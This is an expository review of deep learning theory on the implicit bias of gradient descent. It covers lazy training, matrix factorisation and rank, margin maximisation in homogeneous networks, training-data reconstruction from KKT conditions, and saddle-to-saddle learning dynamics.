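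The least-L1 solution can predict better than the least-L2 solution from the same number of examples, but this advantage depends on only a few inputs being relevant. Woodworth and colleagues note that if $r$ of $d$ coordinates have nonzero weights and the inputs are Gaussian, the least-L1 solution needs on the order of $r\log d$ examples to predict well, while the least-L2 solution needs on the order of $d$. With 10 relevant coordinates out of 10,000, that is about 92 examples versus 10,000, ignoring constants.

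They also looked for the transition in nonlinear networks by multiplying the standard random starting weights by $\alpha$. On MNIST, they trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units, tuning the step size separately for each $\alpha$. Every run fitted all 60,000 training images. Test error was about 1.4 per cent for $\alpha \le 2$ and about 2.4 per cent for $\alpha \ge 50$. Training only the output layer, on top of random hidden features, gave 2.7 per cent. The starting scale changed which interpolating solution the network reached, though the lazy solution was still fairly good. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. In these experiments, the usual starting scale, $\alpha = 1$, was close to the edge of the lazy regime, so neither limit exactly describes ordinary training.

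The difference is easiest to see in a ReLU network that takes a single number as input. When a network with 10,000 hidden units was initialised at a small scale, it learned a function that joined the training points with straight lines. At a large scale, it learned a smooth curve resembling a cubic spline, and the curve's shape depended on the relative scale of the two layers.

Much of the early theory reached the lazy regime by letting the network's width go to infinity. Zhao cautions that a theorem of this kind may explain why training converges without explaining how networks learn features.

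### Quantities that training cannot change

Substituting $a = u + v$ and $b = u - v$ gives the diagonal network a more familiar form, $w = ab$, the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight. Gradient flow on $u$ and $v$ follows the same path as gradient flow on $a$ and $b$, but twice as fast. The constant product $uv = \alpha^2$ becomes a constant difference, $a^2 - b^2 = 4\alpha^2$.

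The difference $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant because of a symmetry. Multiplying $a$ by a nonzero number and dividing $b$ by the same number leaves $ab$, and so the loss, unchanged. The loss therefore has zero slope in that direction, so $a\,\partial L/\partial a = b\,\partial L/\partial b$. Since $a^2$ changes at the rate $-2a\,\partial L/\partial a$ and $b^2$ at the rate $-2b\,\partial L/\partial b$, the two squares change at the same rate. A ReLU unit has the same symmetry, so the squared length of its incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights also stays constant. Gradient descent with finite steps conserves these quantities only approximately, with an error per step proportional to $\eta^2$.

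The conserved difference confines $(a, b)$ to a hyperbola. When it is nonzero, $ab$ can still take every value, so the constraint rules out some weight settings but no functions. When $a = b$ at the start, the two stay equal, so $w = a^2$ and training cannot reach negative values of $w$, although the architecture can express them.

The difference also controls how lazy the network is. Gradient flow on $a$ and $b$ moves $w$ at a speed proportional to

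$$a^2 + b^2 = \sqrt{4w^2 + (a^2 - b^2)^2}$$

A large imbalance between the layers makes this speed almost independent of $w$. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that the transition depends on the sum of the squares of the two layers' starting weights. Training can therefore be lazy even when the product of the layers starts out tiny, if one layer is much larger than the other. In a simulated regression problem with a sparse true solution, balanced starting weights gave the best predictions.

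For a linear network with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, the conserved quantity is the matrix $W_2^\top W_2 - W_1W_1^\top$. Most of the theory below assumes this matrix is zero, which is approximately true when the initial weights are small and random.

### Matrix factorisation and the nuclear norm

In matrix completion, the training data are some of the entries of an unknown matrix, and the task is to predict the others. One method is to write the matrix as a product $W = W_2W_1$ and run gradient descent on the two factors. This is the same as training a two-layer linear network with several outputs. If the factors have large enough dimensions, the product can be any matrix, so the parameterisation puts no limit on the rank.

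Every matrix can be written as a sum of terms, each the product of a unit column vector, a unit row vector and a nonnegative number called a singular value. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. The nuclear norm therefore relates to rank as the L1 norm relates to the number of nonzero weights.

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, conjectured that with small enough steps and initialisation close enough to zero, gradient descent on the factors converges to the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the measurements. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, when initialised at a small multiple of the identity. In that case the eigenvectors stay fixed, and the problem reduces to a diagonal network in the eigenvalues. The measurement matrices in matrix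 completion generally do not commute, so the proof does not usually apply there.

Their main experiments tested whether gradient descent could recover a 50 by 50 symmetric matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries. Gradient descent on full-size factors recovered the matrix well from a small initialisation, and the solution had almost the minimum nuclear norm. Gradient descent on the entries themselves fitted the measurements but did not recover the matrix. With only 25 measurements, too few for recovery, descent on the factors still tended towards solutions with a low nuclear norm.

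They also solved a grid of small problems, filling four observed entries of a 3 by 3 matrix with every combination of ten values in each of 15 patterns. From starts of norm 0.001 or less, most solutions had nearly the least nuclear norm. On MovieLens, a table of film ratings with 943 users and 1,682 films, the match was looser:

| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Least nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
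| Gradient descent on the factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on the entries | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Gradient descent on the factors reached a solution whose norm was 6 per cent above the minimum, and that solution predicted better than the minimum-norm one. Gunasekar and colleagues said that gaps like this might come from the finite starting scale or numerical error, or might mean that the conjecture had to be weakened.

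The starting scale and the width also affect the solution here. Woodworth and colleagues completed a 10 by 10 matrix of rank 1 from 60 entries, using factors of width $k$ whose weights started with standard deviation $\alpha$. When $\alpha^2k$ was well below 1, the solution had close to the minimum nuclear norm. When $\alpha^2k$ was well above 1, the unobserved entries hardly moved from their starting values, like the unlabelled entries in the three-bit table. A wide factorisation can therefore train in the lazy regime even though its product starts near zero.

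### Depth favours low rank

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, trained products of $N$ matrices. Assuming a balanced start, they derived an equation for each singular value $\sigma_r$, where $u_r$ and $v_r$ are the corresponding column and row directions:

$$\dot\sigma_r = -N\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/N}\;\, u_r^\top\,\nabla\ell(W)\,v_r$$

The last factor is the slope of the loss with respect to $\sigma_r$. The power of $\sigma_r$ comes from the chain rule. When the layers are balanced, each has the singular value $\sigma_r^{1/N}$, so changing one layer's singular value changes the product in proportion to the product of the other $N-1$, which is $\sigma_r^{(N-1)/N}$. This term appears squared because it multiplies both the gradient for that layer and the resulting change in $\sigma_r$.

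Suppose the loss has the same slope with respect to two singular values, 1 and 0.01. With one layer, they change at the same rate. With two layers, the larger changes 100 times as fast, and with three, 464 times as fast. Small singular values therefore tend to stay small while a few large ones fit the data.

Arora and colleagues tested this on random 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, using factorisations of depth 2, 3 and 4. The step size and the standard deviation of the starting weights were both 0.001. Every depth recovered the matrix when they revealed many entries, but depths 3 and 4 predicted the missing entries much better than depth 2 when they revealed few.

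They then compared these solutions with the matrix of least nuclear norm. With few entries, gradient descent reached a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a continuous version of rank that depends on how evenly the total is spread across the singular values. The effect was stronger at depth 3 than at depth 2. Halving or quartering the starting scale changed the results at depth 2 but not at depth 3. Using few entries makes it possible to distinguish a bias towards low nuclear norm from a bias towards low rank. With enough entries, the matrix of least nuclear norm is also the matrix of least rank, so successful recovery supports both explanations equally.

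Depth does not always change the solution. Arora and colleagues also proved that when the measurements commute, the solution reached in the limit of small initialisation has the least nuclear norm at every depth. This rules out the guess that deeper networks minimise a norm that approximates rank more closely.

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, described the implicit bias as an algorithm rather than a norm. They showed that, under some assumptions, gradient flow on a two-layer factorisation with infinitesimal initialisation is equivalent to greedy low-rank learning, which fits the data with a low-rank matrix and raises the rank only when it can make no further progress. Because the algorithm is greedy, it may not find the lowest possible rank. Li and colleagues used the equivalence to construct counterexamples to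 the nuclear-norm conjecture. With three or more layers, the match between gradient flow and greedy low-rank learning depends much less on how small the initialisation is, which agrees with what Arora and colleagues saw.

### A case in which every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a 2 by 2 problem in which low norm and low rank pull in opposite directions. Three entries are known and $x$ is missing:

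$$W = \begin{pmatrix} x & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

| Missing entry $x$ | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62, 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10, 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01, 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.00 |

Every matrix that fits the known entries exactly has determinant $-1$. But under gradient flow from a balanced start, the determinant of the product never changes sign. If it starts positive, then $W_{11}W_{22}$ must stay larger than $W_{12}W_{21}$. Once all three known entries are within 0.01 of their targets, $W_{12}W_{21}$ is at least 0.98 and $W_{22}$ is at most 0.01, so the missing entry $W_{11}$ must exceed 98. As the loss goes to zero, $W_{11}$ goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the matrix. The matrix's effective rank falls towards 1, although every matrix that fits exactly has rank 2.

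Under the usual symmetric random distributions, the initial determinant is positive with probability one half, however small the initialisation. The theorem holds at any depth of two or more, but it assumes that the loss reaches zero, which Razin and Cohen proved only for depth 2 with an initialisation proportional to the identity. In their experiments, the missing entry grew as the loss fell, even when the initialisation was unbalanced. The runs eventually departed from the predicted curve, sooner at depth 2 than at depth 3 or more.

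The divergence depends on the observed zero being exact. If that entry is 0.01, the least-nuclear-norm solution has $x = 0.01$ and a nuclear norm of 2. Training with a positive determinant must end with $x$ at 100 or more, where the nuclear norm is at least 100.01. So choosing the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among all those that fit gives the wrong answer here as well.

The example is stronger evidence against norm minimisation than it is for rank minimisation. At $x = 100$ the matrix has rank 1, but it also has the smallest nuclear norm of all the fits that training from such a start can approach. The constraint on the determinant explains the large entry without any preference for low rank. Arora and colleagues' experiments and Li and colleagues' counterexamples are better evidence that rank describes the bias more accurately than norms do.

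It is therefore settled that no single norm describes the solution in every matrix factorisation problem, but what does describe it is less clear. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that no explicit formula is known for what gradient flow minimises here, and treats the bias as a heuristic for minimising rank. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) also calls rank a potentially more useful interpretation than norms. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) used matrix factorisation to compare gradient descent with random draws of the weights (discussed in a later section). Their argument needs only the known results that gradient descent predicts well in this setting, so it does not help decide between norm and rank.

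## Do nonlinear networks also end at a maximum-margin solution?

With the logistic loss, the weights of a linear classifier grow without bound and their direction converges to the maximum-margin separator. In many ReLU networks the direction also converges, but the limit is only guaranteed to meet the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, so another direction may have a larger margin.

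### Networks whose output scales with their weights

Doubling the weights of a linear classifier doubles every score and changes no prediction. Take a ReLU network with $p$ layers and no biases (constants that a unit adds to its input). Doubling all its weights multiplies the output by $2^p$, because each layer contributes a factor of 2. Such a network is homogeneous of order $p$:

$$f(c\theta; x) = c^p f(\theta; x) \quad\text{for every } c > 0$$

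Its predictions depend only on the direction of the weights, so it makes sense to ask which direction training approaches.

A bias on the output breaks homogeneity. Suppose a two-layer network computes 3 on some input and then adds an output bias of −4, giving −1. Doubling every weight, including the bias, gives 12 − 8 = 4 and reverses the prediction. Biases in the first layer preserve homogeneity, since they act as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. Skip connections, which pass a layer's input unchanged to a later layer, usually break it.

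For a homogeneous network of degree $p$, the score on example $i$ is $q_i(\theta) = y_i f(\theta; x_i)$. The normalised margin is the smallest score divided by $\|\theta\|^p$, so scaling the weights does not change it.

### A margin that cannot fall

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study gradient flow on the exponential loss $L(\theta) = \sum_i e^{-q_i(\theta)}$. They assume that the network is homogeneous and that the chain rule holds along the training path, which it does for ReLU networks. They also assume, without proving it, that the loss falls below 1 at some time. Every term in the sum is then below 1, so every score is positive and the network classifies all the examples correctly.

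From that time on, the theorem describes a smoothed version of the margin:

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\log\big(1/L(\theta)\big)}{\|\theta\|^p}$$

With $n$ examples, $\tilde\gamma$ is below the normalised margin by at most $\log n/\|\theta\|^p$. The loss goes to zero and the norm of the weights goes to infinity, so this gap vanishes. Lyu and Li proved that $\tilde\gamma$ never falls, and that it rises whenever the direction of the weights changes.

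The proof compares how fast the loss falls with how fast the norm $\rho = \|\theta\|$ grows. Differentiating the homogeneity equation with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives $\theta\cdot\nabla q_i = p\,q_i$. Since gradient flow moves the weights at velocity $\dot\theta = \sum_i e^{-q_i}\nabla q_i$,

$$\rho\dot\rho = \theta\cdot\dot\theta = p\sum_i e^{-q_i}q_i \;\ge\; p\,L\log(1/L)$$

The inequality holds because no term in the loss exceeds the whole, so every score is at least $\log(1/L)$. The loss falls at the rate $\|\dot\theta\|^2$, which is the sum of $\dot\rho^2$, from movement outward, and $\|\dot\theta_\perp\|^2$, from movement that changes the direction. Putting these together gives

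$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma \;=\; \frac{\|\dot\theta\|^2}{L\log(1/L)} - p\,\frac{\dot\rho}{\rho} \;\ge\; p\,\frac{\dot\rho^2 + \|\dot\theta_\perp\|^2}{\rho\dot\rho} - p\,\frac{\dot\rho}{\rho} \;=\; p\,\frac{\|\dot\theta_\perp\|^2}{\rho\dot\rho} \;\ge\; 0$$

Without homogeneity, the outward speed would have no fixed relation to the scores, and the first step would fail.

The margin has an upper bound, so it cannot keep rising at a steady rate. Movement that changes the direction must therefore become small relative to the growth in norm, at least along a sequence of times. At those times $\theta$ points almost the same way as its velocity, which is a combination of the gradients $\nabla q_i$ with positive multipliers $e^{-q_i}$. Examples with higher scores have exponentially smaller multipliers, just as in the linear case. This is how Lyu and Li reached their second result, that every limiting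 direction is the direction of a KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) point of the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_i(\theta)\ge 1 \text{ for all } i$$

A KKT point satisfies these constraints and has multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ such that

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\nabla q_i(\theta), \qquad \lambda_i = 0 \text{ unless } q_i(\theta) = 1$$

Finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 is the same as finding the direction with the largest normalised margin, because weights in any direction that gives only positive scores can be scaled until the smallest score is exactly 1.

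The results extend to the logistic loss and to cross-entropy, its multiclass version. For gradient descent with finite steps, Lyu and Li prove them only for networks that are twice differentiable in their weights, which excludes ReLU networks.

The KKT conditions also connect this limit to the neural tangent kernel. Lyu and Li showed that the limiting weights are the maximum-margin solution of a linear classifier whose features are the network's gradients at those weights. Training therefore helps to determine the features, whereas a lazy network keeps the ones it had at the start.

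As in the linear case, convergence is slow. The norm grows like $(\log t)^{1/p}$, even more slowly than the $\log t$ of a linear classifier. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST with SGD and a fixed step size of 0.01. After 10,000 epochs, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 and still rising. With steps that grew as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 after as many epochs, and the loss was below $10^{-800}$. The fixed-step run had therefore reached at most about 15 per cent of the largest possible margin.

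### Does the direction settle?

Lyu and Li's theorem does not rule out the weights circling forever among several limiting directions, and they gave an example of a smooth homogeneous function for which gradient flow does this. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled it out for homogeneous networks built from standard layers, including convolutions, ReLU and max-pooling. They proved that the path of the normalised weights $\theta/\|\theta\|$ has finite length, so the direction converges, and so does the normalised score of every example.

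They also trained a version of AlexNet modified to be homogeneous and a standard DenseNet, and plotted the normalised scores of all the CIFAR training images during training. The scores settled in both networks, even though the theorem doesn't cover DenseNet because of its skip connections and biases.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) helps explain why the second network behaved like the first. It extends the analysis to networks that differ from a homogeneous function by a limited amount, bounded by a polynomial in the norm of the weights. In the example with the output bias, multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the bias by $c$ and the rest of the output by $c^2$, so the bias matters less as the weights grow. Once the loss is low enough, the normalised margin of the homogeneous part stays above a positive constant, and the weights satisfy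 the KKT conditions with a shrinking error.

All these margins use the Euclidean norm. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) instead defines the margin for a general norm to cover other optimisers, which a later section discusses.

### Very wide networks with one hidden layer

A stronger result holds when a network has one hidden layer of unlimited width. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, showed that the limit in this case has the largest margin overall, if the margin is normalised by a quantity called the variation norm. Up to a constant factor, the variation norm of a function is the smallest value of

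$$\sum_j |v_j|\,\|w_j\|$$

among all networks that express it, where $w_j$ and $v_j$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of hidden unit $j$. Because this adds up the sizes of the units without squaring them, it resembles the L1 norm and favours functions that need few distinct units.

The width matters because a unit grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to how much its direction would improve the margin. If the starting units cover every direction, then whenever a direction would improve the margin, a unit points that way and grows faster than the rest. A limit whose margin could still be improved is therefore unstable. If all the units start identical, they stay identical, and the guarantee fails.

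Chizat and Bach assume that training converges, which they could not prove, and they don't estimate how long training takes or how many units the network needs. Their main theorem also requires a differentiable activation such as the squared ReLU. For the ordinary ReLU, they prove a partial result under assumptions they call "arguably too strong".

Their experiments used ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units. The first two input coordinates fell in one of nine small discs arranged in a grid, and the disc determined the label. Any remaining coordinates were noise. In 15 dimensions, training both layers gave lower test error than training only the output layer, which leads to a maximum-margin solution for a fixed kernel. With two-dimensional inputs, training both layers produced decision boundaries made of straight pieces, while training only the output layer produced smooth ones. When both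 layers started from very large weights, the classifier first approached the maximum-margin solution of the initial tangent kernel and later left it for the variation-norm solution. So an early lazy phase does not determine the final result if training continues long enough.

### A KKT point can be far from the largest margin

For a linear classifier, the KKT conditions guarantee the maximum margin because the constraints are linear in the weights. This reasoning doesn't extend to networks, whose constraints are nonlinear in the weights. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, showed that training can end at a point that is not even a local optimum, where some arbitrarily small changes to the weights would improve the margin.

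Their main example has two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1, and a network with two hidden ReLU units. Suppose the first unit starts active on both inputs with a positive outgoing weight, and the second starts inactive on both. The second unit then has zero gradient and never changes. The first must fit both inputs, and its incoming weights turn towards (0, 1), the only direction that treats them equally. After rescaling, the limit is:

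| Solution | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Squared norm of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of training | (0, 2) and (0, 0) | 2 and 0 | 8 |
| Largest margin | (0.96, 0.24) and (−0.96, 0.24) | 0.98 and 0.98 | 3.88 |

The better solution gives each input its own unit and has about twice the normalised margin of the solution that fits both inputs with a single unit. This ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach opposite directions, because a single unit then needs larger and larger weights to fit both.

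If the directions of the incoming weights are uniformly random, a random start meets the conditions for this failure about 0.6 per cent of the time. The conditions require one unit to be active on both inputs, with a positive outgoing weight, and the other to be inactive on both. Each unit has a 7.8 per cent chance of being active on both inputs and the same chance of being inactive on both, and either unit can play either role. With more hidden units, it is more likely that at least one starts out active on just one input. Chizat and Bach's result applies to the extreme case, in which the starting units cover all directions.

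Vardi and colleagues also worked out when the limit must be an optimum:

| Network | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | Global optimum |
| Two-layer linear without shared weights, if no hidden unit has zero incoming weights at the limit | Global optimum |
| Two-layer ReLU without shared weights, if every hidden unit has nonzero input on every example at the limit | Local optimum |
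| Two-layer ReLU in general | None |
| Two-layer convolutional, linear or ReLU | None |
| Diagonal with three or more layers, linear or ReLU | None |

Most of the counterexamples rely on an exact starting point. One uses a two-layer diagonal network and the input (1, 2) from the earlier sections. If both weights for the second coordinate start at exactly zero, they stay there, and training uses only the first coordinate even though the second would give a larger margin. Any small nonzero start for the second coordinate prevents this. The two-layer ReLU example is the only one for which Vardi and colleagues showed that a random start leads to failure with positive probability. They left open whether the others can be strengthened in this way.

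### Squared error and a single ReLU unit

With squared error, the weights can converge to a finite solution, so there is no reason for a margin to appear. Training an ordinary linear model finds the solution nearest the start, and training a diagonal network minimises $Q_\alpha$. Distance from the start and $Q_\alpha$ are both explicit regularisers, meaning functions $R$ of the weights for which training always ends at the interpolating solution with the smallest $R$. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved that a single ReLU unit has no useful regulariser of this kind.

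They considered such a unit, trained from zero weights on three examples:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, $g$, $g$) | 0 |

Any weights $(5, -1, s)$ with $s \le 0$ fit all three examples, whatever nonnegative value $g$ has. The fit with the smallest norm has $s = 0$. Yet the value of $s$ that gradient flow reaches depends on $g$:

| $g$ | Final value of $s$ |
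|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.20 |

The third example affects the result only during part of training. Early on, the second weight rises above zero, so the unit's output on this example is positive when it should be zero. Gradient descent therefore lowers the third weight. Later, the second weight turns negative, the unit becomes inactive on the third example, and the third weight stops changing.

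Each of the four solutions fits the data in all four problems, so if a regulariser $R$ existed, it would have to take the same value at all four. Rotating the inputs rotates the solution, and scaling the labels scales it, so the same argument applies to many other pairs of weight vectors. By linking these pairs, Vardi and Shamir showed that any such $R$ must be constant over all nonzero weights.

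This rules out an exact description, but an approximate one still holds. In the example, even with $g = 5$, the norm is only about 0.1 per cent above the minimum. In general, gradient flow on one ReLU unit never moves further from any interpolating solution. If it starts at zero and fits the data, its final distance from the smallest interpolating solution is therefore at most that solution's norm, so its own norm is at most twice the minimum. Vardi and Shamir point out that this guarantee is enough for standard bounds on test error if a solution with small norm exists.

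They also studied a network with one hidden ReLU unit and a trainable outgoing weight. For this network, a regulariser could express only the balance between the layers, which gradient flow conserves anyway. This result depends on an assumption about where training converges, which they supported with simulations but did not prove.

The difficulty arises when examples interact. If the inputs are orthogonal, a step on one example does not change the unit's output on another, and earlier work found that gradient flow reaches the minimum-norm solution exactly. Random inputs in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this to study networks with one or two ReLU units. It showed that the set of examples on which each unit is active quickly stabilises, and that gradient descent with small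 finite steps then ends close to the minimum-norm solution. For $n$ examples whose $d$ coordinates all have variance 1, the paper proved upper and lower bounds of order $\sqrt{n/d}$ on the distance between gradient descent's solution and the minimum-norm solution, so the distance is small but not zero.

The theorem requires $d$ to be at least a large constant times $n^2$, even when all the labels have the same magnitude. With 100 examples, that means well over 10,000 dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and there are far more training images than that, so the dataset does not come close to meeting this condition.

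### Recovering training examples from the weights

The KKT conditions have a consequence for privacy. In a network with one hidden layer, they imply that the incoming weights of hidden unit $j$ are

$$w_j = v_j\sum_{i\,:\,w_j\cdot x_i > 0}\lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i$$

The weights are thus a combination of the training inputs on which the unit is active. Anyone who knows the weights can try to solve for those inputs.

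Haim and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, used the KKT equation to recover some of the training images from a network's weights. Their method searches for inputs $x_i$ and nonnegative multipliers $\lambda_i$ that make the right-hand side of the equation match the known weights as closely as possible. It can recover only examples on the margin, because examples with scores above the minimum have $\lambda_i = 0$ at the limit and drop out of the equation.

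Whether it can separate those examples depends on the number of units and where they are active. In the two-input example above, the limit of training has a single active unit with weights (0, 2). These weights are a multiple of the sum of the two inputs, so the inputs (2, ¼) and (−2, ¼) would have produced the same weights. In the solution with the largest margin, each unit's weights are a multiple of one input and therefore reveal that input's direction. A wide network with units active on many different subsets of the data gives many equations for the same unknown inputs.

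The first experiments covered only two-class problems, networks with small starting weights and at most 1,000 training examples. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the method to several classes and to networks trained on 5,000 examples. It also replaced the small starting weights with weight decay, which is more common in practice. With weight decay, a similar equation holds without assuming infinite training time, because wherever the gradient of the loss plus a squared-norm penalty is zero, the weights equal a combination of the gradients on the training examples. The paper leaves convolutional and residual networks, and datasets as large as the full CIFAR-10, to future work.

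The successful reconstructions from small starting weights also suggest that the KKT conditions can hold closely enough to be useful after a finite run, at least for small datasets. This was not obvious, because the fixed-step runs on MNIST were far from the largest margin.

### Networks that predict well but are easy to fool

A larger normalised margin should make a network more robust, meaning that an input must move further before its predicted label changes. Lyu and Li note that this distance is at least the example's score divided by the greatest rate at which the output can change with the input. In their experiments, training for longer improved robustness on both training and test images. But even when a network has the largest possible margin, a small change to an input may still reverse its prediction.

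Suppose the data form 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, 50 in each class. The cluster centres are orthogonal and have length 100, and the network has one hidden ReLU layer without biases. If we treat each centre as one training example, the network with the largest margin has one active unit for each class, and that unit's weights are proportional to the sum of the class's centres. Combining the centres requires much less total weight than using a separate unit for each centre.

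| Change to a cluster centre | Length of the change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate | About 100 | Score usually changes by less than 0.2, from 1 |
| A step away from all centres of its own class and towards all centres of the other | 10 | Score falls to 0 |

Random noise barely overlaps with either unit's weights, so the network classifies new points around each centre correctly. The deliberate step moves only slightly along each of the 100 centres, but the two units add up these movements. With $k$ clusters, a step $1/\sqrt{k}$ times as long as the input is enough to reach the decision boundary.

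A more robust network exists, with one unit per cluster. Each unit has a first-layer bias that keeps it inactive until the input is at least halfway from the origin to that cluster's centre. Reversing the network's prediction at a centre requires an input change of at least 50. But the squared norm of its weights is about 700 times as large, so a preference for small weights strongly disfavours it.

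In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei and colleagues (2023) proved that gradient flow leads to this combination of good predictions and fragility in two-layer ReLU networks when the data form clusters with weakly correlated centres. Their argument starts from the KKT conditions, so it holds even if training does not find the largest margin. It also covers networks with many more units than they need to fit the data, even though such networks could express a robust solution.

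## In what order does a network take up simple and complex functions?

The margin theorems describe where training ends. Before then, a network that starts from small weights often passes through a series of simpler functions. With squared error, the weights stop changing once the network fits the training data, so if one of these simpler functions fits, training never reaches the more complex ones.

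### Two patterns, learned one after the other

Consider a two-layer linear network with two inputs and two outputs, which computes $W = W_2W_1$. The training input (1, 0) has the target output (4, 0), and the input (0, 1) has the target output (0, 1). The network has to learn two patterns, one of strength 4 and one of strength 1. Suppose both layers start as the same small multiple of the identity matrix, so that the patterns do not interfere with each other. Under gradient flow on half the squared error, the network's current strength $a$ for a pattern with target strength $s$ obeys

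$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a)$$

This is the earlier singular-value equation at depth two. At first $a$ grows exponentially at the rate $2s$, and it levels off as it approaches $s$. Starting from $a_0$, it reaches half its target at

$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$$

With $a_0 = 0.001$, this gives $t = 1.04$ for the strong pattern and $t = 3.45$ for the weak one.

| Time | Strong pattern (target 4) | Weak pattern (target 1) | Loss |
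|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

At $t = 2$ the network has learned the strong pattern almost perfectly and the weak one hardly at all, so $W$ is almost exactly rank one. A smaller initial value $a_0$ makes the separation sharper. With $a_0 = 10^{-6}$, the half-way times are 1.9 for the strong pattern and 6.9 for the weak one.

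A one-layer linear model trained from zero on the same examples does not learn in stages. Its equation is $da/dt = s - a$, so both patterns are half learned at $t = 0.69$, and their learned strengths stay in a 4 to 1 ratio throughout. The stages therefore come from the product of two layers.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the general case. They split the correlation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with a singular value as its strength, and showed that the time to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its strength. Their solutions assume special starting weights but closely match simulations that start from small random weights. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) notes that experiments extended the result to deep nonlinear networks trained with SGD.

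In the two-pattern example, training eventually learns both patterns, so the order matters only if training stops early. When several functions fit the data, the order also affects the final solution. Suppose we train the same network to complete a 2 by 2 matrix in which three entries are 2 and the fourth is unknown. If the weights start out tiny and balanced, the first pattern to grow can fit all three known entries by itself, and it fills the missing entry with 2. The loss is then almost zero, so nothing pushes the network towards rank two, although infinitely many rank-two matrices also fit.

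### From one saddle to the next

The slow periods in the example occur near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some direction still lowers the loss. Training starts near the saddle where both strengths are zero, then slows again near the saddle with strengths 4 and 0. This run does not pass near a third saddle, at strengths 0 and 1, because the strong pattern grows faster. To reverse the order, the strong pattern would have to start below about $4 \times 10^{-12}$ while the weak one started at 0.001.

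This sequence of plateaus and sudden drops in the loss is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, give a single explanation of it that covers several architectures. They measure a function's complexity by the smallest number of units the architecture needs to express it. One of these architectures is self-attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different positions in a text, and its units are attention heads.

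| Architecture | Unit | What increases from stage to stage |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected | Hidden neuron | Rank |
| ReLU, fully connected | Hidden neuron | Number of kinks in the function |
| Convolutional | Convolutional kernel | Number of kernels |
| Self-attention | Attention head | Number of heads |

One explanation starts from the fact that a wide network contains the stationary points of narrower ones. A network with one hidden unit usually cannot fit the data, so even its best weights leave some loss. If we copy that unit into a wider network and set all the other weights to zero, the function stays the same. The gradient is also still zero, because a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero receives no gradient. Under mild conditions, such a point is a saddle of the wider network's loss.

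Some relations between units also persist during training. A unit whose weights are all zero stays that way, and two identical units stay identical. In a ReLU network, units whose weights are positive multiples of each other keep the same ratio, and in a linear network any linear dependence among the units persists. A network that satisfies one of these relations behaves like a narrower network, and one that nearly satisfies it can behave like a narrower network for a long time.

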